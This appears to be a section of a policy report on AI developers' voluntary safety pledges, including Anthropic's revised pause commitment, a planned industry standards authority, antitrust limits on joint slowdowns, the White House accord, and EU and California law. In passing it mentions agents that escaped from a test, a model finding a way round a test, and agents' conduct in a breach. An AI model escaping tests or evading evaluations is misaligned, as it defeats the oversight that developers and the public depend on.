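| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | None |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Up |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Down |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | None |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Down |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Down |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | New |

Every company did badly on preparing for systems that might match or exceed human abilities, with Anthropic and OpenAI getting the best grade, a D+. The experts also judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a danger limit. METR had found conditions for halting development in the policies of eight companies, including these four.

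The institute cannot check what companies tell it, and it acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish a secretive company from an unsafe one. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area, so a different panel could have produced different grades. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral would surely remain with a different panel, but the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to be meaningful.

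The institute also has its own views. Two of the ten indicators on sharing information reward companies for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement it organised in 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. A company could reasonably reject that statement and still be open about its risks. The evidence also predates the Hugging Face breach, the pauses and the embedded evaluators, so the index doesn't cover how the companies behaved in the most eventful months of the year.

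### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made the best-known promise that was later broken or revised. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause training if its models were becoming dangerous faster than it could put the required safeguards in place, whatever anyone else did. Other companies copied the general approach, and it influenced the commitments made in Seoul.

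Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing safety goals and regular Risk Reports, some of which outsiders review.

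Anthropic gave several reasons. If a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful research on the best models. The company had also found that tests rarely showed clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against the best-equipped government hackers, were probably beyond any one company without state help. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped when it wrote the first version.

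Critics found this too convenient. The index's reviewers spoke of a "moving goalpost", and the institute urged Anthropic to restore the pledge. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* he worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm. Another problem is that the new condition would excuse Anthropic from pausing in a close race, when no developer has a significant lead and the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

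Anthropic's strongest reason for the change is the one about tests, because a promise to stop at a line is hard to keep if nobody can tell where the line is. But that is a reason to draw a better line, or to have an outsider judge when the company has reached it. It doesn't explain why a rival's position should matter, and Anthropic's only reason for that part of the change is competition.

Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what it had promised. Ordinarily, only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. If Anthropic promised the public that it would pause, the public never released it. Anthropic can answer that it always said it would revise the policy, and that it changed the terms openly before they required it to stop. This is a fair defence against the charge of deceit. But it also means the original pledge was much weaker than it looked, and people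 who joined or praised the company because of it were relying on a promise the company could rewrite.

### Competition or learning

Competition may explain some of this record: companies may drop promises that slow them down once their rivals go ahead. Another possible explanation is that companies revise early promises as they learn what works, much as engineers revise a safety manual.

If companies were changing their promises mainly because they were learning, they would tighten some demanding promises and loosen others, and they would cite evidence about danger. If competition were the main reason, they would loosen the demanding promises, keep the easy ones, and cite their rivals.

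The record on pausing fits competition better than it fits the idea that companies learned more about safety. Four leading companies weakened their promises to pause, and some of them cited competitors. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It is unlikely that four companies independently learned that the promise hardest to keep was also the one that did least for safety.

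Companies show more signs of having learned about openness. Testing of finished models missed what went wrong at OpenAI, and within months both leading companies had let evaluators see earlier stages of development. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are easier for outsiders to check than a promise about a pause that might never come up. Companies have also published fuller safety policies. But public pressure explains part of this improvement too. The Future of Life Institute notes that the fuller policies appeared as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, and OpenAI announced its evaluators after a widely reported accident and a commitment to the White House.

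Anthropic dropped its pledge in February but still paused some of its training in August. A written promise may therefore matter less than how frightened a company's leaders are by what they have just seen. That is encouraging when the warning is an accident that does limited damage, but shared safety also requires preparing for dangers that come without such a warning.

Both explanations lead to similar advice about which voluntary promises to rely on. A company is likely to keep a promise that requires little sacrifice and that outsiders can check, such as publishing a risk report by a certain date. It is much less likely to keep an unconditional promise to accept falling behind its competitors. A promise to give evaluators access falls in between, since access takes staff time and exposes secrets but need not delay a release. Apollo's four months at OpenAI end in about March 2027, when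 OpenAI will have to decide whether to widen the access, extend it unchanged, or let it lapse.

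## Whether rival companies can run shared safety themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic each set their own terms for the evaluators they admit. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to found a self-regulatory body, an organisation that an industry runs or pays for and that sets rules for its members. If every frontier developer joined, the body could set common terms of access for evaluators, common tests and common rules for reporting incidents.

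### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He wrote that its funding should be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because it would need first-rate engineers and a lot of computing power. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers.

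Most other details come from unnamed sources quoted or paraphrased in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* summarises the planned functions, and *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) also covers the arguments over membership.

| | Stated publicly | Reported from unnamed sources |
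|---|---|---|
| Founders | OpenAI says it is working with Anthropic and Google | The three were already talking before Amodei's September essay |
| Name and launch | Nothing | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| Functions | Hassabis wants tests of the most powerful models before release | Support outside testers, write rules for incident reports, set qualifications for auditors, and define how companies should carry out their voluntary promises |
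| Funding | Hassabis expects most of it to come from industry | No figures |
| Membership | Nothing | Undecided, but the first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models |
| Enforcement | Nothing | Nothing |

The founders have not agreed whether the authority should test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the working group think it lacks the resources to do enough. The group has considered Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, as scientific advisers, but nobody has confirmed either appointment. If the authority decides who may audit AI companies, Barnes would be an awkward choice because METR is an auditor.

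FINRA has powers that the companies cannot copy by agreement. American law requires firms that trade securities for the public to join it, whereas a developer that disliked a decision of the new authority could resign. FINRA can fine its member firms and bar people from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case.

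The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. According to 李, the White House drafted an order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the companies to reach agreement within the industry first. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' existing association, doubted that another organisation would solve much.

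The government may still get involved. In October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026). Clayton once chaired the SEC, so he knows how FINRA works. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that he may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation. As of early December 2026, the three companies had not announced a launch.

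### Nuclear operators: inspections with consequences

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island that March. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice, and gives the plant a rating. The operators' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating can cost the owner money. It can also embarrass the chief executive. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO's president showed every company's ratings to a closed meeting of the industry's chief executives.

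INPO sometimes needed the government's help. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's persuasion works partly because the Commission can close a plant.

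American reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The Commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Neither INPO nor the Commission prevented a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid.

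INPO keeps its ratings and plant reports confidential. This encourages operators to admit mistakes to one another, but it leaves people who live near a plant unable to judge it for themselves. An AI authority could likewise learn more by promising secrecy, but the public would then have to trust it to act on what it learned.

### Chemical companies: a code without sanctions

In 1988, after the Bhopal disaster, the American chemical industry's main association adopted Responsible Care, a program that required members to accept codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution. At first nobody outside the companies checked whether they followed the codes, and the association expelled no one for ignoring them.

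Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that more than 3,000 plants reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996, and gave the most weight to the most poisonous chemicals. They calculated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, then checked whether each plant emitted more or less than that. This let them compare members with other companies even though the members tended to be larger.

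King and Lenox found no sign that the programme had made its members cleaner. Members improved more slowly than companies that had never joined. The companies chose whether to join, so the comparison is weaker than an experiment, and some members may already have made the easiest cuts. Even so, if the programme had worked well, members should have kept up with non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it requires.

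In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that Responsible Care had reduced accidents at members' plants by about two thirds, a benefit that emissions figures don't include. Their companion study found that it had increased toxic pollution. This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while slow emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, an AI authority without sanctions might help developers prevent embarrassing failures but do little about risks that fall mainly on outsiders. The chemical association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s.

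| Condition | Nuclear operators after 1979 | Chemical companies in the 1990s | Frontier developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | Several dozen | Well over 100 in the association | A handful at the front |
| Competition for customers | Weak, since most had regional monopolies | Strong | Very strong |
| Agreement on good practice | High, because reactors were a mature technology | Varied with the product | Low, because models and tests change every few months |
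| Penalty from the industry | Higher premiums and pressure from other chief executives | None at first | None announced |
| Regulator behind the scheme | Could close a plant | Could enforce pollution laws, but not the industry's codes | Strongest in the EU; no general federal licence to release a model |

Like the nuclear industry, AI has few companies, so developers could easily notice if one of them broke the rules. But AI companies compete with each other, as chemical companies do, and that is probably the condition that matters most. A nuclear operator in Ohio could tell one in Florida how to avoid an accident without losing customers, whereas OpenAI may reveal how it trains its best models if it tells Google why a training run went wrong.

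The developers could copy INPO's link to insurance, but insurers would have to cover more of the losses from AI accidents before premiums had much effect. Pressure from customers might work better. If governments, banks and hospitals bought only from certified developers, losing a certificate would cost a company more than its membership fee. The authority would then have real power, so it would matter more who controls it and whether competition law allows the arrangement.

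### What competition law lets rivals agree on

American antitrust law bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts rule some agreements illegal, such as agreements to fix prices or jointly cut output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

| What rivals agree to do | Likely treatment in the United States |
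|---|---|
| Share technical safety findings | Usually lawful if they leave out prices, customers and business plans |
| Use common tests | Usually lawful if the process is fair, outsiders can take part and each company decides how to respond to its results |
| Ask legislators for a safety law | Generally protected, even if the law would hurt competitors |
| Slow down together | Very risky, because it resembles an agreement to reduce output or quality |

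In 2014, the antitrust agencies said that properly designed exchanges between companies about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this policy a useful model for AI, but says it may not cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. A developer would therefore take much less legal risk by warning its rivals about a trick that defeats their safeguards than by discussing launch dates for their next models.

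Even a sincere concern for safety may not excuse a joint slowdown. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about an engineers' society that banned competitive bidding. The society said that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable, and left such exceptions to Congress.

Suppose a joint three-month delay would deprive subscribers of product improvements worth 40 and spare the public expected harm of 100, measured on the same scale. A legislator could weigh those figures and approve the delay, but under the engineers' ruling a court might refuse to consider the harm avoided.

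In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had made an illegal agreement to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely mainly on events of 12 September, when the other companies' leaders publicly supported Amodei's essay, and also cite the employees' letter from July. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

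The companies can reply that agreeing with an essay is different from agreeing to a plan, and that none of them promised the others a date or a limit. But making a statement in public doesn't automatically protect a company. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, for using a call with investors to invite its rival to end a price war. A promise to slow down if competitors do the same might look like a similar invitation, though it would otherwise be a sensible way out of the race.

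### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei foresaw this problem and in his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. OpenAI called a waiver unnecessary. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption than Amodei proposed, one covering a coordinated slowdown.

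Officials appointed by presidents of both parties were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that genuine safety work needed no exemption because the law did not forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern.

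The sceptics are probably right about shared findings and common tests. Miller, a lawyer, also argues in the Law360 article *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a proposed project in advance. Under a 1984 law, companies that register joint research with the government face lower damages if they lose a lawsuit.

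Lawyers have not settled, however, whether rival companies can agree to a joint slowdown. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether companies that coordinated the release of new capabilities would need special protection. A letter from the Justice Department promising not to bring a case would offer only limited help, because the department cannot stop subscribers from suing.

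An existing law, the Defense Production Act, might help. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence purposes and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials must take part in the meetings and monitor them, whereas Amodei thought the government need not participate. An agreement on emergency response would suit the Act better than an open-ended slowdown, for which Congress should probably pass a specific law.

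An American exemption would not protect companies in Europe. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The carmakers had legitimate technical discussions too, but they used some of the meetings to reach this agreement.

### The case for public authority

That case supports a broader worry that companies running shared safety can set their own duty at a level they already meet. In 1969 the American government sued the country's carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme to delay equipment that reduced smog. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. An AI authority run by companies could cause similar delays without anyone lying, for example by choosing tests that current models pass and spending years discussing harder ones.

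Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, argues in *Techlash* (2023) that when governments are slow to respond to new technology, the people who build it make the rules for their own benefit. He wants a specialised public agency to oversee digital companies. It would work with industry on codes of conduct, but public officials would approve and enforce them.

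Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, says that existing laws can deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and that AI companies are not exempt from those laws. While in office, she warned that a few companies controlled the data, chips and cloud services that any new AI company would need. If the same companies decided which models were safe to sell, they would control something else their rivals need.

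Companies have used standards bodies to shut out competitors before. In the 1980s, when a fire-safety association might have approved plastic pipes for electrical wiring, makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. The proposal failed by four votes. The Supreme Court later held that the steel companies could be liable to the plastic maker. The steel companies may have been sincerely concerned about safety, but they also had sales to protect.

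Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, already accuses the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He has an interest in the matter, since Cohere competes with them. But even a fair test can exclude small companies if it costs enough. If certifying a model cost $20 million, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual sales at its third-quarter pace, but 20% of sales for a company that takes in $100 million.

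Even if the companies are honest, a public authority has the further advantage of answering to the public. Milton Friedman complained that executives who take on the work of government have no mandate from voters. Voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk, courts can hear complaints against an agency, and journalists can request its documents. Outsiders would have none of these powers over a private authority unless a law granted them. A private authority could also weaken democratic control by making legislation look unnecessary, and by the time its failures became obvious, its members might have enough money and influence to block a replacement.

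For these reasons, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In September, more than 20 countries and the European Union went further and called for binding government oversight to replace self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. OpenAI itself has endorsed part of the argument. In June, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions" (Fortune, 2026).

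### Why the companies want to go first

The companies' best reply is that the public authority their critics want does not yet exist in Washington. Congress made little progress on AI before the midterm elections in November. The White House told the companies to agree among themselves first, so they can hardly wait for it to act. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were still calling for tighter rules at the end of November, which also lets them deny that they want to replace legislation.

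Developers also know things that officials don't, such as how agents behaved in the Hugging Face breach. They can change a test within days of learning that a model has found a way round it, while an agency that had to consult the public on every change could take a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation might also be unable to pay for the necessary engineers and chips.

These are good reasons for developers to start work on common tests now, but weaker reasons for them to control the body permanently. A government can hire experts, borrow them from companies or pay an outside laboratory, and legislators can set a general duty and leave the technical details to standards that can be updated often. FINRA and INPO both have the industry's expertise and a regulator above them.

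The companies could answer much of the criticism by designing the authority carefully. They could give people from outside the industry a majority on its board, base fees on revenue, and admit any developer that meets published criteria. They could also require the authority to publish its test results and to hand its powers to a public agency if Congress creates one. These measures would not give the authority a democratic mandate, but they would make it harder to use against competitors or the public.

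### People who oppose both

Some people want neither an industry authority nor a new public one. President Trump has called warnings about AI "hoaxes", and Huang said in September that the prediction that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science". If they are right about the danger, most of the harm from a slowdown would be unnecessary. Patients would wait longer for new medicines, and workers and businesses would lose time to paperwork. Small companies would suffer most because they have fewer lawyers.

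The argument about China holds even if AI is dangerous. If American developers slowed down and Chinese developers did not, the Chinese government might gain an advantage in cyberwarfare or intelligence. The world could then face the same danger from models that American regulators and companies had less influence over. This is a strong objection to a long slowdown that binds only Americans. Supporters of a long slowdown need either an agreement that includes China or a convincing reason to think the American lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety.

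The argument about competition with China, like the one about competition between companies, is a much weaker objection to testing models or reporting serious accidents. China already requires companies to pass a security assessment and register many AI services before offering them to the public. An American company that reported how its agents had escaped from a test would not give China the model. If some of the information could help an adversary, the company can report it confidentially to its own government.

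Opponents also differ over how much government they would accept. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, told a conference in Singapore in October that cybersecurity could not be left to international institutions that move slowly, but he wanted nations to strengthen their own defences. Zuckerberg and Huang opposed the draft order for a joint authority, yet both signed a weaker agreement with the White House.

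### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that President Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of control:

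1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they might help with cyberattacks or weapons, or break into other systems by accident.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outsider assesses the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outsider.

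Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, the accord's four commitments add little to what the leading developers had already promised. Its line about the companies meeting regularly to set standards and best practices could matter more than the rest of the document if it worked as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. But a one-page voluntary document cannot change antitrust law, so the companies could probably do no more than cite it as evidence that the government encouraged their meetings.

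The signatories have since accepted deadlines. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies would set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that the independent oversight would begin by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will be able to see whether the companies have hired auditors, but they may not learn what the auditors find, since the accord's reports go to the companies' own directors.

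Voluntary promises can still acquire some legal weight. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that they can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that did not sign. For example, if all six signatories had hired outside auditors, an accident victim suing a developer that never hired one could use that to argue that the developer had been careless.

### Contributions that the law already requires

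Several legislatures have gone further than the accord. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that refuse must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

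California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report dangerous incidents to the state.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> operations of computing in training | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
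| Safety plans | Signatories of the code give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model | Large developers publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments |
| Outside testing | The code requires it in many cases | Large developers say whether they used outside testers, but need not use them |
| Serious incidents | The code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
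| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Three percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, at its third-quarter pace, would be about $2 billion. The maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 equals what the company takes in every eight minutes. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. This protection may matter more than the fine, because regulators rarely discover such dangers by themselves.

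Illinois has added duties for frontier developers in its own law, SB 315. State laws like this one show that some public authorities are ready to act, though a state government can do less than a federal one about an accident abroad. These laws are also vulnerable, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The EU is building its own ability to test AI models. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the AI Office has hired two consultancies and France's national testing laboratory to develop ways to measure what models can do in a cyberattack. Their work could lead to compulsory technical audits of powerful models before release in Europe. The planned industry authority could help by sharing its tests, but the AI Office would decide whether they were good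 enough.

Neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 53 makes developers pay into a common fund for safety research. SB 53 created a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, but left the state to find the money. Legislators have mostly required companies to share information and be careful with their own models, which fits the arguments based on risk. A developer could meet all these duties and still leave others to pay for basic research.
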